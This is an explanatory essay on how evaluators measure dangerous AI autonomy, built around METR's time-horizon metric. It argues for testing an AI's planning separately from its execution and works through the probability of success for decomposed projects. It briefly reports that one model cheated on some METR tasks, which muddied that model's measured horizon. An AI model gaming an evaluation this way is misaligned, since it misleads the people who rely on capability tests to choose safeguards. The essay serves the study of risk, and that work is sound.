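# Testing an AI's planning separately from its execution in assessments of dangerous autonomy

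## Planners, executors and how AI autonomy is measured

Evaluators test advanced AI systems for dangerous autonomy, meaning the ability to complete a long project without human help when the project is harmful or outside human control. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples, developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and self-replication, in which an AI copies itself and adapts outside anyone's control. Automating AI research is another example, because a system that designs and builds its own successor without human involvement could improve faster than people can check it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how the AI company Anthropic uses its own models for research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using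 AI to speed up its own development*, METR found human researchers still in control, but also signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

Many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on the results of capability tests, so a misleading test could lead them to choose the wrong ones. Most tests of autonomy are end-to-end tests, in which the AI does the whole task itself and the evaluator scores only the outcome. The AI being tested is an agent, which consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and sometimes other agents to direct.

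### Two roles in a long project

Suppose a chain of clinics wants new software for booking appointments, and a skilled engineer working alone would need 400 hours to write it. Someone splits the job into 40 subtasks of ten hours each, such as building the database, the calendar or the reminder messages. Whoever splits the job is the planner, and whoever completes a subtask and returns the result is an executor.

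The planner first decomposes the project, deciding the subtasks, their order and their dependencies. The database has to come early because the calendar and the payment link both read from it, while the receptionists' screens and the reminders can be built at the same time. The planner then delegates, choosing who does each subtask and writing their instructions. Instead of just "Build the reminders," a good instruction gives the format of the incoming data and a check that the finished piece must pass.

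Bad decomposition often shows up during integration, when the planner checks and combines the returned work. For example, if the calendar stores appointments in local time and the reminder code expects universal time, each piece passes its own checks, but patients get their messages an hour early. The planner also has to revise the plan if, say, the payment provider withdraws the interface that six subtasks relied on. It must then decide which of those subtasks to keep and whether any finished work has to change.

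An executor also does some planning, because ten hours of coding requires deciding what to do first, but it plans only its own task. The executor working on the payment link organises its own ten hours and doesn't need to know why the calendar came first.

Papers on AI agents often call the planner the orchestrator, lead agent or main agent, and the executor the worker or subagent. These are roles, and the same model can fill both. A person can plan for AI executors, and a model can direct copies of itself if the scaffold allows it. A single agent taking an end-to-end test has to both plan and execute.

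### The time horizon

METR's time horizon, developed by Kwa and colleagues, is the best-known measure of AI autonomy. It is the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs.

The researchers began with 170 software and research tasks, ranging from single actions that take a person a second to projects of up to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run thirty times faster. The researchers timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose times the researchers estimated themselves. They then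 ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. Where scores were graded, they set the threshold for success at human performance.

The last step fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running between 0 and 1, to the results:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 5 minutes to 10 minutes lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount as going from 5 hours to 10 hours.

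The same curve gives an agent's horizon at any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. If an agent's 50% horizon is ten hours and its 80% horizon is five times shorter, at two hours, the curve gives it a 20% chance on a 50-hour task. It also gives the agent about a 4% chance on the whole 400-hour booking system, but that figure is pure extrapolation, since no task in the original suite came near that length.

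The fit has known weaknesses. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, written by one of the paper's main authors, METR pointed out that the 80% reading isn't really an independent measurement, because a curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately. The assumption about logarithms is also doubtful in places. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without it and found that difficulty for AIs barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range the relation is close to linear, so the assumption does less harm for the tasks that matter here, which take several hours.

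METR's note defines an AI's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace at 50% success, though people often take it for the time an agent can run unattended. According to the note, AIs usually work much faster than people on the tasks they solve, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less than ten hours. Running for three days on a job that would take an engineer one hour does not give an agent a three-day horizon.

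### METR's readings in late 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimate that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, rising from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for its o3. Later estimates are longer and much less certain. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. It put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the Opus 4.6 figures literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

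To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, evaluators need many tasks that it fails, and these are in short supply. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left little basis for an upper bound. Most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 under the name Time Horizon 1.1, but METR (2026) acknowledged at the release that it still had relatively few tasks too hard for the newest models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, by the count in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cotra notes that the human completion times for many of the long tasks are also guesses, so the measurement is least reliable for the best current models.

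A second problem appeared in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs. Metavert lists a horizon of about 11.3 hours if the runs count as failures, 71 hours if METR excludes them, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite.

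Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reportedly have a time horizon of about one human working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is reported to double about every 3.6 months. These figures deserve some caution because they come from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report in The Information. In January, Cotra gave only about a one-in-five chance that the horizon would pass 40 hours by the end of the year.

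The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis dated 29 November, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

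Estimates from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October agents were completing 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success is below half even for the shorter tasks, which are far shorter than a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data of this sort as proof that METR's chart badly misleads about current capabilities.

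Some of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on tasks from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on these tasks than the code's maintainers, and the agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take a newcomer much longer, and METR bases its time horizons on newcomers' times. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because real tasks are also messier, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents do worse on messy tasks of the same length.

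### What an end-to-end score mixes together

METR's January note lists further limits that matter when using horizons in assessments. Horizons vary widely by field, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. A 50% horizon of ten hours doesn't mean people can safely delegate every shorter task, because some work is only worth automating at 98% reliability or better. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, far more than METR has.

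The limit that matters most for planning is that every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most human work lasting months involves collaboration. According to the note, it is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean replacing a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or doing that person's job with no feedback. METR had no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a human that could settle this. Witkin, who criticizes the whole method in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the original paper's admission that none of its tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents, and that coordinating with them would probably make tasks harder.

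So the original horizon barely measures delegation. A 30-hour task requires decomposition and some integration, but the agent is dividing and combining its own work. The planner of the booking system has to write instructions that someone else can follow, then judge work it didn't see being done. The open-ended tasks in the November update come closer to testing a planner's judgement. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and by Newsroom America's account the staff found none of them useful. But designing an evaluation isn't the same as running a project, and long work may in any case turn out to be mostly bundles of shorter work.

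METR's task results combine planning and execution into one number. An agent that writes excellent code but loses its way on anything with more than a few parts could have the same ten-hour horizon as one that plans sensibly but writes buggy code, because the only result the logistic fit uses from each run is a pass or fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) hints at which is weaker, remarking that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps. But that struggle could come from bad plans or from small slips adding up.

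To learn more, someone has to read the transcripts. Kwa and colleagues did this for 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They attributed 4 of the GPT-4 failures and 6 of the o1 failures to poor planning or poor choice of tools, which they counted as one category. Both models are old now, and the two counts aren't directly comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Half of o1's failures were runs that it abandoned too early, which can happen because the agent lost track of the plan or because it got stuck on a single step.

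## Deciding whether an assessment needs a separate planning test

An evaluator can test planning by itself by giving the AI reliable executors, which are people or programs that almost always complete any well-specified subtask below a set size. The AI then only has to break the task into subtasks, delegate them and combine the results. This kind of test takes more work to build than another batch of long tasks, so an assessor needs a reason to expect end-to-end scores to be misleading. Cotra gave perhaps the clearest such reason in early 2026, in the Planned Obsolescence blog post where she also raised her forecasts of AI progress.

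### How work splits as it gets longer

She begins her argument with short tasks, which people can hardly divide at all. When a programmer spends an hour debugging one failing test, each step depends on the previous steps and the exact state of the code, so it would be hopeless to have one person read the error message and another change the line. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better. But whoever writes the rules of the game soon needs to know how the graphics work, so the fastest method is probably for one person to do all of it in a day.

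Dividing the work starts to help with month-long tasks. If the job is an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory panel, and a design document helps even somebody working alone. Cotra thinks a team nearly always can and should break up a project that needs several person-years. She suspects that very few tasks inherently take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. A mathematician's year of work on one conjecture may be an exception, but most big software projects look to her like "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat".

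If every long project could be split into shorter tasks, AIs wouldn't need year-long horizons to complete year-long projects. Once they could consistently do tasks of about 80 hours, or two working weeks, manager AIs (planners) could divide up the project's current goal and worker AIs (executors) could each do a piece. They would have to keep records good enough that no single agent needed to hold the whole project in memory. Cotra thinks AIs might do far more of this record-keeping than human teams do, since they are cheaper and more patient. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had the same idea and tentatively guessed that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks.

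Cotra doesn't expect this to work fully. Even on carefully tracked projects, it helps a lot if everyone has a feel for the bigger picture, and tickets don't capture all of that. She also guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without the bigger picture to carry it out might itself be a two-month task.

The 80-hour figure depends heavily on that guess. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so the six-month project is about 1,000 hours long and the splitting takes about 330, which is four times longer than the tasks the managers can do. If an agent's 50% horizon is 80 hours and its 80% horizon is, as before, five times shorter, the logistic curve gives it about a 10% chance of completing the whole project alone. With perfect executors it would only have to do the splitting, but its chance would still be only about 23%. The managers could share out the planning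 too, but one of them would have to divide that up first. These figures also treat planning as ordinary software work, and only a test of planning would show whether an agent is much better or worse at it than the curve implies.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The research organisation Ought explored a more extreme version starting in 2018. In the thought experiment behind Ought's *Factored Cognition*, you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a hard question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who each have 15 minutes too. Each copy can have 100 assistants of its own. One layer of assistants adds 25 hours of labour and a second adds 2,500, but nobody works for more than 15 minutes or knows the big picture. The person at the top has only 15 minutes to understand the question well enough to divide it into tasks. Ought left open which tasks could not be done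 this way.

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) is closer to how evaluators think now. Ngo called a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t, and METR has noted that its time horizon metric resembles this definition. He thought a 1-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into subtasks that don't need the full context. He listed supervising large projects among the things a 1-month AGI would have to do well, so he too treated planning as a task with its own length.

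Ngo also thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human at writing down effective multi-step plans for the real world, while the best humans would still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. He added that writing a plan down doesn't get you very far, since the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and try again. A model's written plan is therefore weak evidence of how well it can pursue one, and the test has to continue long enough for something to go wrong and for the model to revise its plan.

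### Solo time and team time

METR measures a task by its solo time, which is how long it takes one skilled person working alone. Cotra reports that her METR colleague Tom proposed using team time instead, which is the calendar time a large team would need. He thought it might be a better proxy for a task's intrinsic difficulty.

The clinics' booking system shows the difference between solo time and team time. Its solo time is 400 hours, or 40 subtasks of ten hours. If the longest chain of subtasks that must be done in order contains six of them, no team can finish in less than 60 hours. With another 20 hours for planning at the start and 20 for integration at the end, team time is about 100 hours. If the clinics want ten unrelated products of the same size, solo time rises to 4,000 hours, but team time stays at about 100 because ten teams can work side by side. An AI that could run one of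 these projects could presumably run all ten, so its horizon in solo time would look ten times longer without any gain in skill.

This hardly mattered up to early 2026 because, according to Cotra, the two times were very similar for tasks as short as METR's. They could diverge quickly for longer tasks. If Tom is right, each doubling of the horizon in solo time should start to take less time than the last. Cotra thought this could be starting as she wrote, which made her own forecasts harder to make.

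Ngo similarly extended his framework to (t,n)-AGIs, which beat any group of n humans working together for time t. Solo time corresponds to n = 1, and team time to a large n.

Team time has problems as a measure, though. Communications of the ACM (2019) discusses several published studies and cost models of software projects, which agree that spending more can shorten a project only to some minimum schedule but disagree about what that minimum is. The article also stresses that reaching it takes good management as well as money. Team time therefore assumes a competent human planner, and the AI may not plan that well. Hiring large teams to time each project would also be very expensive, so evaluators would probably estimate team time from the dependencies between subtasks.

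Some critics doubt that any kind of time measures difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* counters that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, and it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Using team time solves this problem only in some cases. One person with a shovel would need far more than a lifetime to dig a canal across Mexico, while a huge team would need much less, so team time at least stops the canal from looking harder than everything else people do. But a bigger team wouldn't obviously have discovered information theory any sooner. It seems safest to use one-person time and team time as rough descriptions of a project's size, not as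 scales of difficulty.

A third measure came out of a discussion around the same time as Cotra's post. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, the author estimated the 50% horizon on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas, such as rebuilding an existing program. The estimate was between a month and several years, roughly 20 or more times longer than on METR's suite. A commenter suggested asking instead for what T an unlimited supply of people could solve the task if each of them worked on it for only T hours.

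The commenter argued that T is short for much of this work. Someone new to the project can pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, write a fix and check that nothing else has broken. The next person does the same with another test. A huge team working like this would write poor code and make many mistakes in areas the tests didn't cover, and the commenter thought AIs were failing in roughly that way. If so, the real horizon might be a few days or a week.

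The post's author broadly agreed and made the definition more precise. Under the revised definition, an AI has a "decomposed time horizon" of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for one week before someone replaces them, with total labour capped at about 100 times what the task would normally need. The cap keeps the measure from rewarding endless brute force.

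### How a solo horizon can mislead in both directions

A model's solo horizon can understate risk when the model plans well and the project can be divided into subtasks. An agent with a ten-hour horizon has about a 4% chance of building the booking system alone. But if it could divide the work into ten-hour subtasks and order another attempt whenever one failed, executors that succeed half the time would need about two attempts per subtask. The project would then take about 80 attempts instead of 40, which is much more work but still feasible, as long as the planner can recognise failures.

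Some of the most worrying projects probably do split well. The Alignment Forum commenter gives the example of searching for software vulnerabilities, where different people can look in different places and then concentrate on the promising leads. AI research may be another. One reader of *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, reports from experience of language-model research that projects last three or four months on average, even major ones rarely take more than nine, and the work is unusually easy to automate compared with software engineering as a whole. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar guess about AI companies, though its author admits to not knowing. If they are right, even modest horizons matter. The Alignment Forum post's author thinks an AI with a one-week decomposed horizon could speed up AI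 research a lot, while an ordinary one-week horizon would matter much less.

The solo horizon can also overstate risk when a model works well alone but can't run a project. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR has suggested that a horizon of one month might be enough for an AI to cause catastrophic harm to society. But self-contained tasks barely test delegation, so an assessor who took a one-month horizon as evidence that a model could run a month-long operation with many participants would be assuming that the model had the necessary planning skill.

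Employers make this kind of inference about people when they use week-long work trials to fill jobs that last for years. It works fairly well because people who do well for a week tend to do well for longer. But according to the LessWrong post, AIs already pass many work trials and yet can do far fewer of the jobs. An AI could plausibly chain week-long tasks into year-long ones, the post argues, but only if it could do week-long tasks from real work. By the time it could, its measured horizon on METR's neater tasks might be several months.

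*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, by the software engineer Steve Newman in Second Thoughts, gives the best account of what a soloist could be missing. In 2005 Newman and two friends spent about four months, or one person-year, building the first version of what became Google Docs. They could keep the whole system in their heads and dealt with problems as they came up. His later company, Scalyr, spent about 100 person-years on a system for analysing huge volumes of computer logs. Midway through, its largest customer left. The company took months to decide on a new direction, then planned several years of changes to a complex system in steps small enough for the team to handle. Newman says he could not have done this in 2005.

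He concludes that an AI able to plan one-year projects won't necessarily manage larger ones. This is one person's experience, and people learn to manage in ways that AIs may not need to. Still, if he's right, an AI's planning ability has its own limit on project size, and a planning test should use projects as large as the ones the assessor is worried about.

### Objections to testing planning separately

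An assessor might object that only whole systems do harm, so the right test is end-to-end with the best scaffold available, including one that lets the model direct copies of itself. I think this objection is right for any project that the evaluator has the resources to run in full.

The case for relying on end-to-end results alone is weaker for projects too long or too dangerous to run, because the evaluator has no such result. Scaffolds also keep improving. The Alignment Forum post's author, who built a scaffold that mostly does task decomposition, thinks scaffolding already matters once a task would fill about a third of a model's context window, and will matter more for the next generation of models. On METR's suite, though, the author thinks better scaffolding would make only a moderately big difference, because real limits in capability explain most of the failures. The end-to-end score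 also depends on the executors available at the time of the test. If weak executors are holding back a good planner, the system will become more capable as soon as somebody connects the same planner to better ones.

One objection is that reliable executors are hypothetical, because no AI outside a laboratory has a supply of near-perfect workers. This is a fair reason to interpret a pass cautiously, since success with near-perfect executors doesn't show what the model could do with ordinary ones. A failure is more informative, because if a model can't complete a project even when every well-specified subtask gets done, better executors of the same kind won't help. Reliable executors may also be more realistic than they seem, since an AI's user could hire people or bring in a stronger model. According to the Alignment Forum post, heavily decomposed work already corresponds closely to how people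 use AIs.

A deeper objection is that real work doesn't come in separable pieces. Epoch AI, a research institute, argued this in an essay on why AIs with horizons of an hour hadn't automated most hour-long tasks. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models write them fluently. But answering an email about a job requires knowing whether the user wants the job and what their schedule looks like, and following up a conversation requires knowing what the two people said. Epoch AI also rejects as absurd the argument that automating every one-second task would automate the whole economy because people can in principle split any big task into smaller ones. It argues that splitting tasks so finely makes the pieces depend heavily on context and makes it hard to tell which piece caused a failure.

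Newman adds that an executor that discards its memory after each subtask loses what it learned. When he finishes a subtask himself, he understands the problem slightly better and may have found a useful trick for testing the code. Twenty such small lessons can make him rethink the whole approach, which the executor can't do.

These are good reasons to doubt that every project can be split, but they don't show that a planning test is pointless. Cotra agrees that tiny pieces are hopeless, and her argument concerns pieces of a week or more, which leave an executor time to read the background. AIs may also suffer less than people from having to catch up. According to the Alignment Forum post, they are already extremely good, relative to humans, at taking in a complicated situation that someone has written down reasonably clearly. A planning test can measure how much gets lost between subtasks,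 but not if the test project consists of tidy modules with a known correct split. The planner then never has to cope with Newman's difficulty, and the result will overstate its ability.

Every executor also does some planning. If an executor can take on a 100-hour subtask, it may do most of the planning that the test should measure. Evaluators can limit this by capping the size of subtasks. The smaller the cap, the more planning is left to the model.

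Finally, someone who can't do a piece of work may be unable to split it well. A planner who had never written calendar software might not foresee the clinics' mismatch over time formats. Newman makes a similar point about senior engineers, who needed years of experience with Scalyr's system to see that a month of separate faults had one cause. If planning skill comes entirely from execution skill, a separate test would take more work and only measure the same thing again.

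I find this the most serious objection to the test, and argument alone can't settle it. If it is right, planning and execution skills rise together, and an assessor would need results from several models to check that. The objection gives some reason to doubt that a model that performs poorly when working alone is a brilliant planner, but no reason to assume that one that performs well alone can plan, because being able to do every part of a project doesn't mean knowing what the parts are.

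### When a separate test is worth its cost

A separate planning test is most likely to be worth building when all or most of the following are true:

- The harmful project is too long or too dangerous to run from start to finish, so any end-to-end estimate would be an extrapolation.
- Human teams already do this kind of work in parallel, or the pieces are cheap to check, as in a search for software vulnerabilities.
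- The model's users could get better executors than its own copies, whether hired people or a stronger model.
- The result could change which safeguards the developer uses. If the safeguards already assume a competent planner, a good score changes nothing.

An end-to-end test is enough if any one of these is true:

- The model has already completed a comparable project by itself or by directing its own copies. It has then shown both skills, and a poor score on a separate planning test wouldn't make it safer.
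- The evaluator can afford to run the whole project several times with a scaffold that lets the model delegate.
- The work is so short or so sequential that team time is about the same as solo time, as Cotra says it was for METR's tasks of up to about 20 hours.

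## Working out whether planning or execution limits a long project

An assessor who builds a separate planning test needs a way to relate its score to the end-to-end score. A simple one is to treat a long project as three things that all have to go right:

success = D × E × I

D is the probability that the planner decomposes and delegates soundly, meaning that the project would work if every executor followed its instructions exactly. E is the probability that the executors then complete every subtask correctly, and I is the probability that the planner integrates the correct pieces into a working whole. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates deciding which steps to take from carrying them out, but has no separate term for integration.

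If any one of these failures makes the whole project fail, the formula is just the chain rule of probability. The substantive assumption is that the other two numbers stay the same when the evaluator replaces one part, such as the executors.

E usually falls fastest as projects grow, because it is the product of the success probabilities of all the subtasks. Suppose each executor on the clinics' booking system completes its ten-hour subtask 95% of the time. The probability that all 40 succeed is 0.95^40, or about 13%. For a 50% chance, each executor would have to succeed 98.3% of the time.

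### What checking and retrying can fix

The 13% figure assumes that the planner accepts the first attempt at every subtask. If it can instead check each result perfectly and request up to three attempts, a subtask fails only when all three attempts fail, which happens about once in 8,000 times. The chance that all 40 subtasks succeed is then about 99.5%, and the project takes about 42 attempts on average instead of 40.

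Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the checker passes every correct result but also one wrong result in five, and the planner keeps ordering attempts until one passes. Out of 100 attempts, 95 are correct, and one of the five wrong ones also passes. So 95 of every 96 accepted pieces are correct, and the chance that all 40 are correct is (95/96)^40, or about 66%. More attempts can't raise this, because the planner stops at the first result that passes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule: with unlimited attempts, the share of correct answers approaches the checker's precision, which is the proportion of accepted answers that are right. In its comparison of 37 open models, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker of a different model family. A planner whose executors and checkers are all copies of itself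 will probably gain less from retrying than calculated here.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checking programs for 222 tasks. The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of wrong solutions, depending on the model, so the worst model's programs let through about one in five. They accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions. In the records analysed, around nine in ten rejections of valid solutions came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Programs written by the top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% of valid solutions. If its false rejections cluster in the same way, roughly a dozen of the 40 booking subtasks would have a check that no correct piece could pass, however many times it was retried, and the planner would have to work out that the check was at fault.

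Using a model as the judge tends to produce the opposite error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checkers' error rates, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on a set of mathematics problems. At those rates, the booking system would have an E of about 43% with unlimited attempts.

Good checking can still help a great deal. On Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a perfect selector could find a correct solution to 98.9% of tasks by choosing from the pooled attempts of every system on the leaderboard. Ordinary model judges couldn't choose between attempts 27% of the time because they gave them tied scores. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler over two weeks. He explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*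 that most of his effort went into the tests and the environment, because agents with an imperfect verifier would solve the wrong problem.

If nobody can write a check, the planner can give the same subtask to several executors and let them vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, accept an answer once it leads every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

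1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.95 and a lead of three votes, the chance that all 40 subtasks succeed would be about 99.4%. Meyerson and colleagues used this method with a small model to solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without an error. But they counted votes by looking for exactly matching answers, which works for moving one disk but not for ten hours of code, because no two executors would write identical code. They also supplied the strategy, so the experiment didn't test D.

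Retrying is a quick way to fix execution errors, because another attempt takes only ten hours and the planner can often recognise a good result. It helps much less when the plan is wrong. If the instructions for the reminders contain the time-format mistake described earlier, three executors will follow them correctly and all build the wrong piece, so a vote among them will be unanimous. If the planner wrote the check from the same misunderstanding, all three versions will pass it. The error may not be found until integration, when trying a new plan could mean repeating much of the 400 hours of work.

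Carlini's agents had no planner and chose their own work. When they began compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Better executors would probably have done the same. Carlini solved this by splitting the work himself. He had an existing compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so each agent could look for bugs in different ones.

### Two models with the same score

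Suppose two models have the same end-to-end score, each completing 30% of a set of projects, and integration never fails, so I = 1. Model A plans well but executes badly, with D = 0.9 and E = 1/3. Model B has the opposite profile, with D = 1/3 and E = 0.9.

If somebody connects both models to near-perfect executors, model A's success rate rises to 90%, while model B's rises only to 33%. An assessor who had only the original end-to-end scores would have no reason to treat the models differently, although buying better executors would make model A far more dangerous.

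Four tests on the same projects can recover the factors. The evaluator supplies a good plan, reliable executors, both or neither, and the AI does the rest. Integration has to stay with the AI in all four, or the scores won't be comparable. With D = 0.6, E = 0.5 and I = 0.8, the results would be:

| Test | What the AI does | Score | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | Plans, executes, integrates | D × E × I | 24% |
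| Plan supplied | Executes, integrates | E × I | 40% |
| Executors supplied | Plans, integrates | D × I | 48% |
| Both supplied | Integrates | I | 80% |

The both-supplied score gives I directly. Dividing the executor-supplied score by it gives D, at 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and dividing the plan-supplied score by it gives E, at 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. These three tests are enough to find the factors, so the end-to-end test is free to serve as a consistency check. If the factors are independent, then

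end-to-end × both-supplied = plan-supplied × executor-supplied

because both sides equal D × E × I². In the example, 0.24 × 0.8 and 0.40 × 0.48 both come to 0.192.

The same equation can predict an end-to-end score for a project that is too long or too dangerous to run that way. The evaluator multiplies the plan-supplied score by the executor-supplied score and divides by the both-supplied score. The prediction is reliable only if the independence assumption holds, so the evaluator should first run all four tests on smaller projects and check whether the equation holds there.

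Doing that properly takes many runs. With 100 independent runs of each test and the scores in the table, random variation alone could make the two sides of the equation differ by a factor of about 1.6. The supplied parts also have to be very good. If each of the evaluator's 40 executors succeeds 99% of the time and nobody checks their work, all 40 will succeed in only 67% of runs, and the evaluator will wrongly blame the AI's planning for the failures in the other third.

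### Where the model breaks down

METR's data suggest that repeated attempts at a task are not independent, although calculations for retrying assume they are. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Fithian's re-analysis, which found that an AI's repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails a task once is therefore quite likely to fail it again.

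Even a little of this correlation greatly lowers the chance of success. Suppose half of the executors' 5% failure rate comes from random slips and half from subtasks they can never do. Perfect checking and unlimited retries remove the slips, but the chance that all 40 subtasks are possible is only 0.975^40, or about 36%. The earlier estimate that executors with a ten-hour horizon could build the booking system in about 80 attempts has the same weakness. If their 50% success rate means that they always complete half the subtasks and never complete the others, no number of attempts will be enough unless the planner splits the impossible subtasks differently or finds another executor.

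Differences in difficulty between projects can also distort the consistency check. Suppose half the projects are easy, with D = 0.9 and E = 0.8, and the rest are hard, with D = 0.3 and E = 0.2. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.5, and I is still 0.8. But the end-to-end score is 31% instead of 24%, because good plans and good execution tend to occur on the same projects. The two sides of the equation come to 0.25 and 0.19, even though the factors are independent within every project. With 100 runs per test, the evaluator probably wouldn't notice this gap. Comparing projects of similar difficulty reduces the problem.

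The model also assumes that the planner gets the plan right or wrong once, at the start. In practice planners revise their plans, and what they learn from execution affects how well they revise. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose planner writes a check for each subtask. The system allows three attempts and makes a new plan if all of them fail. Replanning raised its accuracy on a hard set of programming problems from 31% to 41%. A similar system with generic checks gained nothing from replanning on the same problems. The AI models tested are old and the tasks short, but the result suggests that a planner's D depends partly on how informative the failures are.

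If an executor almost never fails on well-specified subtasks, a failure gives the planner fairly strong evidence that its instructions were bad. With an ordinary executor, the planner can't tell whether the instructions or the execution caused the failure. The executor-supplied test may therefore overstate how well the model would replan in the field, in which case the end-to-end score would be lower than the other three tests predict.

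Subtasks can also depend on one another, so work that was correct when it was added can later stop working. Near the end of Carlini's project, new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing features. If adding each of the 40 booking subtasks had a 2% chance of breaking something, all 40 could be added without breaking anything only about 45% of the time. Integration then happens throughout the project, and I falls with project size much as E does. An I measured on a ten-piece project will be too high for a project with 100 pieces.

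### The constant-hazard account

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an even simpler account of how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a human would need. This chance is its hazard rate. If it stays constant, the probability of success is

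p(success) = 2^(−t/h)

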